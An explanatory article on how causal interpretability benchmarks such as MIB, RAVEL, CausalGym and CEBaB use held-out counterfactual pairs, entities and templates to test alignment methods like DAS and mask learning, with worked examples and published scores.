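# Held-out counterfactual tests in benchmarks for causal interpretability

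## What is a counterfactual test of an interpretability claim, and why split the data?

Causal interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained neural network reaches its outputs by changing the network's internal state and observing how the output changes. A typical claim is that a language model, when it adds two numbers, computes whether to carry a one and stores the result at a particular place among its activations. A counterfactual test of that claim copies the contents of that place from one run of the network into another, then compares the new output with the output expected if the claim is true. The test is held out if nobody used its inputs to arrive at the claim. Several benchmarks (shared collections of tasks, data and scoring rules) now reserve such tests, and some hide them from the people who develop the methods.

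Most of the networks studied are language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token and layer it produces an activation vector, which is a long list of numbers. Llama2-7B, for example, has 32 layers, and its residual stream, the vector that runs from each layer to the next, has 4,096 entries per token. Researchers can read and overwrite these numbers, but they don't know in advance what the numbers represent, so they have to propose an interpretation and test it.

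### From a claim to a test

The proposal is a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables that is meant to describe what the network computes. Each variable has a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. For example, a causal model for adding two-digit numbers could be schoolbook addition. Its variables are the tens digit and the ones digit of each number, a carry, and the answer. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer depends only on the ones digits, and the digits before it give the sum of the two tens digits and the carry.

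A network could get every sum right without working this way, perhaps through a mix of rules of thumb, so correct answers are poor evidence that it uses a carry. The researcher therefore adds an alignment, which is the claim that particular features at a particular place in the network play the role of a variable in the causal model. Here the alignment might be that two features of the residual stream, at the token of the second number, hold the carry. An interchange intervention tests the alignment by running the network on one input, the base input, with those features set to the values they take on a second input, the counterfactual input.

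*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), pairs the base input "17+25=" with the counterfactual input "30+47=" in a worked example.

In the causal model, the base input 17+25 gives a carry of 1 because 7 and 5 make 12, so the tens come to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the answer is 42. On the counterfactual input, 0 and 7 make 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. We then run the causal model on 17+25 again, but force the carry to 0, its value on the counterfactual input. The last digit is still 2, because it depends only on the 7 and the 5, but the tens now come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model predicts 32.

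Next, we do the same to the network. We run it on "30+47=" and record the two features. Then we run it on "17+25=", stop at the chosen layer and token, overwrite only the two features with the recorded values, and run the remaining layers. If the output is 32, the pair counts as a hit.

The pair makes a good test because 32 is not the right answer to either sum. If the two features have nothing to do with the carry, the network will probably still output 42. If the swap transfers the entire second sum, the network will output 77. Barring luck, the network will output 32 only if the swap changes the carry and leaves the digits alone.

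One hit is still thin evidence. Researchers repeat the test over many pairs and report the share of hits, which they call interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model, $X$ for the variable, $\Pi_X$ for the features aligned with it, and $D$ for a set of pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow\Pi_X(c)}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)\,\Big]$$

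The subscript on $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the swap in the network, and the subscript on $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the matching swap in the causal model. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

This average depends on which pairs are in $D$. Mueller and colleagues point out that when the sums are drawn at random, forcing the carry changes the causal model's answer only about half the time. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 50% on such pairs, provided the network got the base sums right. So an IIA of 50% can be meaningless or quite informative, depending on the pairs.

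The other property is that $D$ is a sample. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define IIA as an average over every combination of inputs the network can receive. A claim about how the network works is a claim about this full average, but nobody can compute it for language models. Researchers instead compute the average over some pairs, and they want to know how well it represents the remaining pairs.

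Some claims concern a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a task. To test such a claim, the researcher instead sets everything outside the circuit to its counterfactual values and checks that the output hardly changes. The resulting scores differ from IIA, but they raise the same concern about which pairs were used to compute them.

### Why the swap uses features

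The simplest things to swap would be single entries of the activation vector, known as neurons. Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network small enough to work out by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 0 or 1, through two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

The output is "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a causal model has one variable for each input, and $h_1$ holds the first. The base input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual input is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the counterfactual to the base makes both variables 1, so the causal model predicts "true". In the network, the same swap changes $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

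The network keeps its inputs completely separate, along directions tilted by 20 degrees from the neurons. Rotating the pair $(h_1,h_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives $x_1$ as the first coordinate and $x_2$ as the second. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the neurons' values are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

A featurizer generalizes that rotation to any invertible map $\mathcal{F}$ from an activation vector to features that a researcher can swap one by one. If $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activation vectors on the base and counterfactual inputs, the intervention computes $\mathcal{F}(h_b)$ and $\mathcal{F}(h_c)$ and replaces the base features in $\Pi_X$ with the counterfactual ones. It then applies $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ to convert the result back to an ordinary activation vector, which the later layers need as input.

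### How methods choose what to swap

A person can guess the right angle when there are only two neurons, but with 4,096 entries there are too many directions to try by hand, so a computer has to search.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the directions. It starts from a random rotation of the activation vector and treats the first $k$ coordinates after rotation as the variable. It then runs interchange interventions on a set of training pairs. For each pair, the causal model supplies the answer the network should give after the swap, and the loss penalises the network for giving that answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the directions change. In DAS, $k$ is chosen by hand, while Boundless DAS, a variant described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023),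 learns it along with the rotation. Both methods need the right answers before the search can start. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) lists the inputs to DAS as an executable causal model and a curated list of input pairs whose counterfactual answers are known in advance.

Mask learning takes the features as given and learns which of them to swap. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1, and during training the intervention blends the two runs:

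$$\text{new features}=(1-w)\circ\mathcal{F}(h_b)+w\circ\mathcal{F}(h_c)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A feature with weight 0 keeps its base value, and one with weight 1 takes its counterfactual value. Training pushes the weights towards a mixture that yields the predicted answers. Gradually changing one setting, the "temperature", drives the weights towards 0 or 1, so the result is a list of features. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also add a penalty that keeps the list short.

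The features under the mask can be neurons, principal components (the directions along which a collection of activation vectors varies most), or features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the vector from that list. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the inverse is only approximate, and Mueller and colleagues add the leftover error back in when they intervene. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives an example in which a mask trained over autoencoder features moves some values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the mask has picked out only the country, the model will now place Paris in Japan and still complete "People in Paris speak" with French.

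Whole-state patching, the crudest option, swaps the entire activation vector at a site. Benchmarks report it as the "full vector" or "vanilla" baseline. It has no featurizer or mask to train on the pairs. In the addition example, it would copy the carry along with everything else in the vector, which late in the network probably includes the answer 77. It does well when the site holds little besides the variable, or when the predicted answer is the same as the counterfactual input's own answer.

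That makes it a useful baseline for the methods that do learn. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines the published scores from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, and finds that DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 entries, while four other methods did so in 92 of their 1,044. But DAS was the only method in the comparison trained directly on the causal effect, an advantage that has little to do with insight into the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* therefore warns that outscoring whole-state patching does not by itself show that a method has localised the variable better.

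DAS and mask learning are both trained on counterfactual pairs labeled with the right answers, and both are evaluated on counterfactual pairs. The principal components or autoencoder features under a mask may come from data that involved no causal model, but the mask itself is trained on pairs labeled using one.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A method trained on pairs can fit chance features of those pairs, and it often has more than enough parameters to do so. For one multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues fit DAS to roughly 300 training examples, using 16 directions for the variable that stores the position of the right answer. Each direction has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1 8B, so DAS has about 65,000 numbers to adjust, though somewhat fewer are free because the directions must stay at right angles to each other. Gradient descent may find directions that produce the predicted answers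 on the training examples and on hardly any others. The alignment has then memorised its training pairs, and its IIA on them reflects the search more than the network.

Early work on DAS did not use separate data for training and testing. Geiger and colleagues report IIA on the training data, taking the best of three random starts, and their main result is 100% on a task about whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this result, because the layers had only 16 or 32 neurons, and DAS could not raise IIA at all on small random networks that had never learned the task. It could raise IIA on random networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. That rise might come from memorised pairs, or from chance structure in the random weights that also steers the output on new pairs. Training IIA would rise in either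 case, so a test on new pairs is needed to tell which explanation is right.

Huang and colleagues report that, in the early layers of Llama2-7B, a variant of DAS found features that did not carry over to entities missing from the training data.

The other kind of overfitting needs no flexible method and no memorised pair. Suppose a research group fits an alignment properly on training pairs, scores it on separate test pairs, dislikes the result, changes the layer or the learning rate, and scores again. Other groups do the same with the same test pairs and publish whatever comes out on top. None of the alignments has ever trained on the test pairs. The choice among alignments has, in effect, because some of them come out ahead by luck and the lucky ones survive. This is adaptive reuse: choosing the next method, setting or hypothesis in the light of earlier scores on the same test set. (How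 much it can inflate a score is a mathematical question with known answers, which a later section takes up.)

Interpretability research is prone to this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which proposes statistical tools for it, describes the usual workflow as sequential and adaptive, with researchers monitoring results, adjusting their evaluation sets and hunting for counterexamples. This is a sensible way to explore a network, but it tends to bias the score. In a mild case within a single paper, Huang and colleagues tried each method at all 32 layers of Llama2-7B and reported the highest score on the test split, so the test data influenced the choice of layer.

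Whole-state patching avoids the first kind of overfitting because it fits no parameters. It can still overfit in the second way, because researchers have to choose the layer and token, and they usually do this by looking at scores.

### What each split is for

Benchmarks split their pairs with both problems in mind. In MIB, methods use the training pairs to find the alignment. DAS learns its rotation on them, and mask learning learns its weights. The validation pairs are for choosing settings that training does not learn, such as the number of directions or the learning rate. Neither set can then serve as an independent test, because a good score on the training pairs may reflect memorisation, and a good score on the validation pairs may reflect trying many settings and keeping the best one.

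*RAVEL* and MIB both add test pairs for the final measurement, and MIB has two sets. Developers can download the public test set and score against it as often as they like, and Mueller and colleagues intend it for quick prototyping. The organisers keep the private test set and run each developer's finished artifact on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition built on MIB, describes the upload for a causal variable as the trained featurizer, its inverse, and the indices of the features that encode the variable.

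An alignment that has memorised its training pairs will do badly on any pairs not used to fit it, including those in the validation set and the public test set. The organisers therefore don't need hidden data to catch it, and a developer can catch it too by computing IIA on fresh pairs.

Keeping the test set private addresses the other problem, which is that developers choose methods based on test results. A public test set gives an unbiased score the first time anyone uses it, but its scores become less reliable each time somebody changes a method because of them. Even a group that never tunes on the test set can be affected, since it may have started from a method that others selected using the same pairs. Developers never see the pairs in a private test set, so they cannot score a hundred variants against them overnight. The protection is partial, because a leaderboard returns a score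 for every submission and a patient developer can learn from those scores.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of this routine. The researchers looked for the carry variable in two checkpoints (saved versions) of a language model that adds four-digit numbers. They trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, compared three random starts on 256 tuning pairs, froze the best one, and then tested it on 64 held-out pairs. The model gave the exact predicted answer on one held-out pair (1.6%) for one checkpoint and eight (12.5%) for the other. The tuning scores had been 3.1% and 9.4%, so picking the best start had evidently not inflated either result by much, though both were low to begin with. The search had failed to find a carry variable, and the clean split prevented anyone from reporting one.

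All of this assumes that the held-out pairs differ meaningfully from the training pairs. If the training set contains the pair 17+25 and 30+47, for example, then 17+26 and 30+47 is technically a new pair, but an alignment that has memorised the first may well get the second right.

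## What can a benchmark hold out, and what does each choice test?

The organisers of a benchmark can hold out pairs of numbers, individual numbers, or whole phrasings, variables, tasks or networks. Each choice blocks a different way for a method to score well without having found the variable it is meant to find. For example, if a method has trained on 17+25, then 17+26 counts as new when only pairs are held out, but not when individual numbers are, because 17 has already appeared in training.

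| Withheld | Claim that a pass supports | Shortcut that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Input pairs | The alignment works on new combinations of familiar inputs | Memorising single pairs |
| Entities | The features carry the variable for names that played no part in the search | Storing a code for each name |
| Prompt templates | The same features carry the variable when the wording changes | Relying on one phrase or token position |
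| Attributes or causal variables | The method can find variables that its developers did not work on | Tailoring the method to a few variables |
| Kinds of counterfactual | The features carry this variable, and not another that tends to change with it | Swapping the wrong variable |
| Tasks | The method works on a new problem | Tuning settings to familiar tasks |
| Target models | The method works on another network | Tuning settings to one network |

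The rows run roughly from easy to hard, but the order can vary by method. Huang and colleagues found that some methods scored lower on unseen entities and others on unseen templates.

A benchmark can test a single fitted alignment on held-out pairs, entities, templates and kinds of counterfactual. A new variable, task or network requires a new alignment, so holding one out tests the method, meaning the procedure and settings that produce alignments. A good method can still produce a bad alignment in a particular case.

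### How cities leak from training into testing

Suppose the causal model of a network includes a step that looks up a city's continent, and the alignment maps the result to a few directions of the residual stream at the city's last token. The base input asks for the continent of Paris, and the counterfactual input mentions Tokyo. If we replace the base input's values along those directions with the counterfactual input's values, the network should answer "Asia".

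With 100 cities there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs. A random 80/20 split puts 7,920 of them in training and 1,980 in the test set. Each city occurs in 198 pairs, of which about 158 on average are in training. A city is absent from training only if all 198 of its pairs fall in the test set, which has a probability below $0.2^{198}$, or about $10^{-138}$. The test set therefore has new pairs but no new cities. About four in five test pairs also appear in training with the base and counterfactual cities swapped.

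An alignment can exploit this even with a single direction $u$. Assume that the city opens the prompt, so that its activation vector $h$ is the same in every pair. The swap replaces the base city's number, $u\cdot h_b$, with the counterfactual city's number, $u\cdot h_c$. Now suppose the search wants to give each city $i$ a number $y_i$ of its own choosing:

$$u\cdot h_i=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,100$$

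In Llama2-7B this is a system of 100 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which has solutions whenever the 100 vectors are linearly independent. The search could find a direction that gives every Asian city the number 1 and every European city the number −1, whether or not the network stores continents at that site. The direction also has to push the later layers towards the right answer, but the spare unknowns leave a lot of freedom to do that. Such a direction acts as a lookup table with one entry per city, and it will probably do about as well on the 1,980 test pairs as it did in training.

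Now the organisers withhold 20 cities before forming any pairs. The other 80 give 80 × 79 = 6,320 training pairs, and the withheld 20 give 20 × 19 = 380 test pairs. The lookup table fails on the test pairs because its equations covered only the 80 training cities. If Osaka is one of the withheld cities, the fit doesn't constrain its number, and a swap from Osaka could insert 0.2 or −3. An alignment with the network's real continent features doesn't have this problem. Benchmarks generally keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so the network must have some way of determining Osaka's continent.

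The remaining 3,200 pairs mix a training city with a withheld one, and the organisers have to set them aside. Training on them would expose the withheld cities. If they were in the test set, they would outnumber the fully unseen pairs by more than eight to one, and in half of them the swapped-in number would come from a city in the lookup table. Organisers can still report a separate score on them.

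Biologists ran into the same problem when predicting which proteins interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme from Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins occurred in training. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) tested crude baselines that used only the balance of positive and negative examples for each drug or protein. On a conventional test of which drugs act on which proteins, these baselines did about as well as advanced models, even when they used only one member of the pair. They fell close to chance when each drug and protein had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative test examples.

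Ahmadian and colleagues also warn that a model can guess about an unseen protein from others with similar sequences, so withholding entities may not be enough. The same could happen with cities. If Tokyo, Kyoto and Nagoya are in the training set, Osaka's vector may be close enough to theirs for the lookup table to get Osaka right. Withholding every Japanese city would be a stricter test.

### What the smaller test costs

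If the true IIA were 80% and the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.8 percentage points on 1,980 pairs and ±4.0 points on 380.

The second margin is too narrow, because the 380 pairs come from only 20 cities. Each city appears in 38 pairs, so if every swap involving one city fails, that lowers the score by 10 points. In the extreme case where success depends only on the counterfactual city, the test amounts to 20 observations and the margin is roughly ±18 points, so a five-point difference between two methods would be very weak evidence that one is better.

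Giving the validation set its own cities leaves even more data unused. Dividing 100 cities 50/25/25, the proportions in *RAVEL*, gives 2,450 training pairs and 600 each for validation and testing, and leaves out the other 6,250. *RAVEL* still has enough pairs because it has 3,552 cities.

When there are few entities, researchers can instead rotate the withheld group. Splitting 100 cities into five groups of 20 and testing on each group in turn gives 1,900 test pairs and covers every city. But this requires five separate fits, and the average score measures the method, so it can't replace a test of one finished alignment that a developer has submitted.

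### Withholding more than names

A prompt template is a sentence frame with slots for the entities. Mueller and colleagues use six for addition, including a bare sum with an equals sign and the question "How much is … plus …?" An alignment fitted only to the bare sum might depend on the equals sign, or rely on a fixed position, such as the third token, which holds something else in a longer prompt. MIB therefore lets developers supply a rule for finding the token, for example "the letter of the correct answer". A template split tests the rule and the features together, so when an alignment fails, the score alone doesn't show which was wrong.

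DAS can't fit an alignment for a variable without examples of the right answers, so the organisers can withhold a variable only while the method is under development. They can then check whether the same settings work for it. This test is more informative about sparse autoencoders than about DAS, because the autoencoder stays fixed and only the mask over its features is new. A pass suggests that the features are useful beyond the variables that the autoencoder's developers had in mind.

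An attribute can also be used to test what an intervention should leave unchanged. For example, swapping only the country of Paris should not change its language. Huang and colleagues test this in *RAVEL*, but they use the same attributes in every split, and their multi-task version of DAS trains on the attributes it is later tested on. A good score from that version therefore doesn't show that the alignment would leave an attribute outside the training set unchanged.

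The kind of counterfactual determines which variables change together. For example, one multiple-choice question in MIB is about the color of salmon meat, with the options A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The causal model first finds the position of the right answer, which is fourth, and then looks up the letter there. If the counterfactual input moves "pink" to third place and keeps the letters as they are, swapping in its position should change the output to C, the third letter in the base input. Swapping in its answer, which is also C, should have the same effect, so these pairs can't distinguish the two variables.

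Another kind of counterfactual moves "pink" to third place and also relabels the options E, Z, F and L. Swapping the position should still produce C, but swapping the answer letter should now produce F. An alignment that is meant to capture the position but actually captures the answer letter would pass on the first kind of counterfactual and fail on the second. A benchmark could publish the first kind and withhold the second. MIB publishes examples of both, which helps developers fit the right variable but also lets them know both kinds in advance.

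Withholding a task addresses a field-wide problem, which Mueller and colleagues warn about: studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions. They included arithmetic and indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary") because researchers had studied them extensively, and two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not. But a task is no longer new once it is published, so maintainers who want to keep testing methods on unfamiliar problems have to keep adding tasks.

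An alignment found in one model can't be applied directly to another, because directions in one network's activation space have no defined meaning in another's. The vectors may not even have the same length. They have 128 entries in Pythia-14m and 512 in Pythia-70m, two small language models that *CausalGym* uses. *CausalGym* chose the learning rate for DAS on three small models, with 14 to 70 million parameters, and kept it for models of up to 6.9 billion, so the larger models were effectively held out for that one setting. The best setting for linear probes (simple classifiers that read a variable off the activations) seemed to depend on the size of the network, so *CausalGym* tried two on each larger model and reported the better result. Huang and colleagues ran their *RAVEL* experiments on Llama2-7B alone, and they advise rerunning the benchmark on a new model before choosing a method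 for it.

### Where CausalGym and CEBaB drew the line

*CausalGym* (2024) keeps the same exact sentence from appearing in both the training and test sets. The benchmark adapts most of its 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests with fewer than 50 items per test, which is too few to train on. To produce more examples, it splits the sentences into slots and recombines their contents. One task changes "The author near the senators" to "The authors near the senators" and checks whether the model's next word changes from "is" to "are".

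For each task, the code samples 200 training pairs and doubles them to 400 by swapping the base and counterfactual inputs. It then samples 50 test pairs, redrawing whenever a sentence already occurs in the training set, and doubles those to 100. This rule is stricter than a random split of pairs because it keeps every training sentence out of the test set, so no test pair can be a training pair with its inputs swapped.

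The training and test sets contain different sentences, but their slots draw on the same words. If the training set contains "The author near the senators" and "The guard behind the managers", then "The author behind the managers" can be a test sentence. Separating sentences would also separate entities if there were only one template with one slot. With several slots, a pass shows only that the alignment works on new combinations of words from the training set.

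Testing on new sentences also doesn't stop a flexible search from imposing its own mapping. The researchers also ran a control task, in which they replaced the two correct continuations with the unrelated words "dog" and "give", and subtracted each method's effect on this task from its effect on the real one. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, DAS had a much larger raw effect than linear probes (9.95 against 3.42, in log odds), but its effect was smaller after the subtraction (2.48 against 3.79). Much of DAS's advantage had come from its ability to produce arbitrary outputs, even on unseen sentences.

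*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) holds out a larger unit, consisting of an original restaurant review and all its edited versions. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews, changing a single aspect each time, such as the food or the noise, and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total. An explanation method predicts how a classifier's output will change when, say, the food goes from good to bad. The score compares this prediction with the actual change in output between the two texts, without swapping activations.

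Abraham and colleagues keep each group of related texts in one split. A random split would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might be in the training set, while a near-copy that calls the lobster terrible and makes the same complaint about the waiter is in the test set. The full training set has 11,728 texts, and the development and test sets have 3,361 in total.

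CEBaB also offers a smaller training set of 1,755 texts, with only one text from each group of a review and its edits. A model trained on a whole group could learn the effect of the food by comparing the texts. The smaller set prevents this, but it also lacks the counterfactual pairs that DAS needs for training.

The splits may still overlap in some ways. The same crowdworker may have written edits in more than one split, though Abraham and colleagues found that knowing the worker had negligible predictive value. Reviews of the same restaurant may also fall in different splits, because the grouping rule does not separate restaurants and the 2,299 reviews cover only 1,084 of them. Any group containing a text without a majority label goes into the training set, which makes scoring unambiguous but limits the test to reviews on which the raters mostly agreed.

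### Hidden items and hidden distributions

The test data for both benchmarks are public. *CausalGym* has about 2,900 test rows, or 100 for each task. Even if the researchers had kept those rows secret, a developer could produce equally good ones by running the project's code with a different random seed. The code includes the templates and tools for generating new examples, according to the project's documentation as indexed by Ecosyste.ms.

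Keeping the rows secret would hide the items but not the distribution that generates them. Hidden items prevent developers from tuning a method to the chance features of one sample. They don't expose an alignment that depends on a quirk of the template, because every hidden item has the same quirk. To detect that, the organisers have to hide part of the distribution, such as the names, the sentence frames or the kind of counterfactual.

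MIB's tasks differ in how much they hide. Its arithmetic questions combine six published templates with pairs of numbers of up to two digits, so every private question belongs to a list of about 75,000 that anyone can generate. Its science questions come from ARC, a public dataset, and only the selection for the private test set is secret. For indirect object identification, the private sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. This hides part of the distribution, but a developer can still roughly estimate the hidden score by writing sentences with other common first names.

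Hiding the distribution also prevents outsiders from checking whether the hidden pairs are sensible, and a developer whose score drops may not be able to find out why.

When the distribution is public, a developer can generate many test pairs and measure IIA more precisely than the organisers can with a small hidden set. If the true IIA is 80%, 10,000 new, independent pairs give a margin of error of about ±0.8 points, while 100 hidden pairs give about ±8. The hidden set is still useful to everyone else because the developer can't choose which pairs count towards the reported score.

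## How does RAVEL test alignments on unseen entities and prompts?

A language model that completes "Paris is a city in the country of" with "France" can usually also give the city's continent and language. If an alignment isolates only the features for country, copying them from a run on Tokyo into the run on Paris should change the country to "Japan" but leave the continent as "Europe" and the language as "French". If the copied features encoded everything about Tokyo, the country would still be correct, but the continent and language would be wrong.

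*RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an alignment changes one attribute without changing the others. Its causal model stores each attribute in its own variable and outputs the one the prompt asks about. A network need not work this way. A city's country determines its continent, so a network has no obvious reason to keep the two facts separate. Changing only Paris's country to Japan, for example, would put the city in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in a given network, in which case no method can get a perfect score.

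| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation, definition |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, gender, country of birth, year of birth, year of the award |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Industry, duty, work location, gender bias |
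| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Color, size, texture, biological category |

### One swap, two scores

Every base input is a query about an attribute, written as a sentence or a JSON fragment, sometimes after a few solved examples. The counterfactual input mentions another entity of the same type. It may also be an attribute query, or Wikipedia text that contains no query.

In an example from the code that Huang and colleagues released, the base input is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the counterfactual input is "in what is now southern Vancouver". The correct label is "Canada" if the swapped features are supposed to hold the country, and "Japan" if they are supposed to hold any other attribute. The expected next word in the Wikipedia text is "Island", so a swap that only carried over that word would match neither label.

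The two labels lead to two scores. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of attributes, $A(E)$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, and $D_A$ for the pairs whose base input asks about $A$. The base input $b$ mentions entity $E_b$, and the counterfactual input $c$ mentions $E_c$. For the features $\Pi_A$ aligned with $A$,

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D_A}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow\Pi_A(c)}(b)=A(E_c)\,\Big]$$

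$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\frac{1}{|D_B|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D_B}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow\Pi_A(c)}(b)=B(E_b)\,\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Cause and Iso are both interchange intervention accuracies. They differ in which attribute the prompt asks about, so they also differ in whether the intervention should change the answer. The score for an entity type is the average Disentangle score over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five entity types.

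An intervention that does nothing gets a Disentangle score of about 48% on Llama2-7B. It never changes the answer, so its Cause score is near zero, but its Iso score equals the network's ordinary accuracy, which averages about 95% on the prompts used for that model. The Disentangle score is slightly higher if some pairs share the same value. An intervention that copies everything perfectly would also score about 50%, with a high Cause score and a low Iso score. Disentangle scores near 50% are therefore poor, and the separate Cause and Iso scores show whether an alignment fails to change the target attribute or changes other attributes too.

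### What is new in each split

Huang and colleagues provide two separate splits, Entity and Context. For Entity, they randomly divide the entities of each type into 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing, and use the same templates throughout. For Context, they divide the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and use the same entities throughout. Neither split therefore tests an alignment on an unseen entity in an unseen template, such as a new city in a new sentence.

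Before testing a network, RAVEL keeps the entities and templates on which the network is most accurate. For Llama2-7B, this leaves 2,800 entities, including 800 cities with 90 templates. The city tests have about 15,000 pairs for Entity and 33,000 for Context, but the evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest because the pairs reuse a small set of held-out cities or templates. The Entity test set has 200 cities, a quarter of the total. If the 90 templates are spread evenly over six attributes, each attribute has about 15, of which only about four are in the Context test set.

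As a control, Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the activation vector at the entity's last token, at layer 7. On unseen templates with familiar entities, accuracy was at least 99% for all 23 attributes. On unseen entities, it was 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year. For the past tense of verbs it was zero, because each verb has its own past tense and a classifier can't choose a label that wasn't in its training data. So the activations identify familiar entities well enough for a lookup table to work, even in new sentences.

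The test entities and templates are public. The *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists training, validation and test files for both. For cities it has 2,041, 970 and 1,126 rows, more than 3,552 in total, probably because some cities share a name. A developer can look at any of them, so the splits prevent overfitting only if developers respect them. (MIB includes a subset of *RAVEL* among its tasks.)

Neither split ever withholds an attribute. A method tested on the language of unseen cities has already trained on the language of other cities.

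### Scores on Llama2-7B in 2024

The original experiments compared seven methods with whole-state patching, always swapping features of the residual stream at the entity's last token. These are the Disentangle scores, in percent:

| Method | Trained on | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
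| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Counterfactual pairs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | Counterfactual pairs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual pairs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | Counterfactual pairs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The first two learned featurizers are built without attribute labels. For each attribute, the researchers then trained a classifier on the features and kept those with large enough weights. The adversarial probe is trained to find directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The remaining methods are trained directly on interventions and score higher on average, although the plain mask scores lower than the probe on unseen contexts.

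The sparse autoencoder scores about as well as doing nothing. This was an early, small test of autoencoders, using 16,384 features and 100,000 Wikipedia training sentences per entity type. The score may also be low partly because the classifier chose features that correlate with an attribute but don't affect the output.

### Why MDAS trains for isolation

When DAS searches for directions that encode a city's country, every training prompt asks about the country. Directions that also encode the continent don't increase the loss, because no prompt asks about the continent. The extra directions may even help, since Huang and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

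MDAS, which they introduced with the benchmark, adds prompts about the other attributes to the training set. On these, the loss penalises any change from the base entity's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDAS}}(A)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A,B)$$

The first term is the ordinary DAS loss. Each term in the sum covers one attribute that the swap should leave unchanged. A direction that encodes both country and continent lowers the first term but raises the sum, which pushes gradient descent toward a direction that encodes only the country.

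On unseen cities, this raised Iso from 51.3% to 89.8% and lowered Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. The Disentangle score rose from 62.1% to 73.4%. MDAS therefore produced fewer correct changes but avoided a larger number of unwanted ones. Plain DAS might still be the better choice for applications in which a missed change is worse than a side effect.

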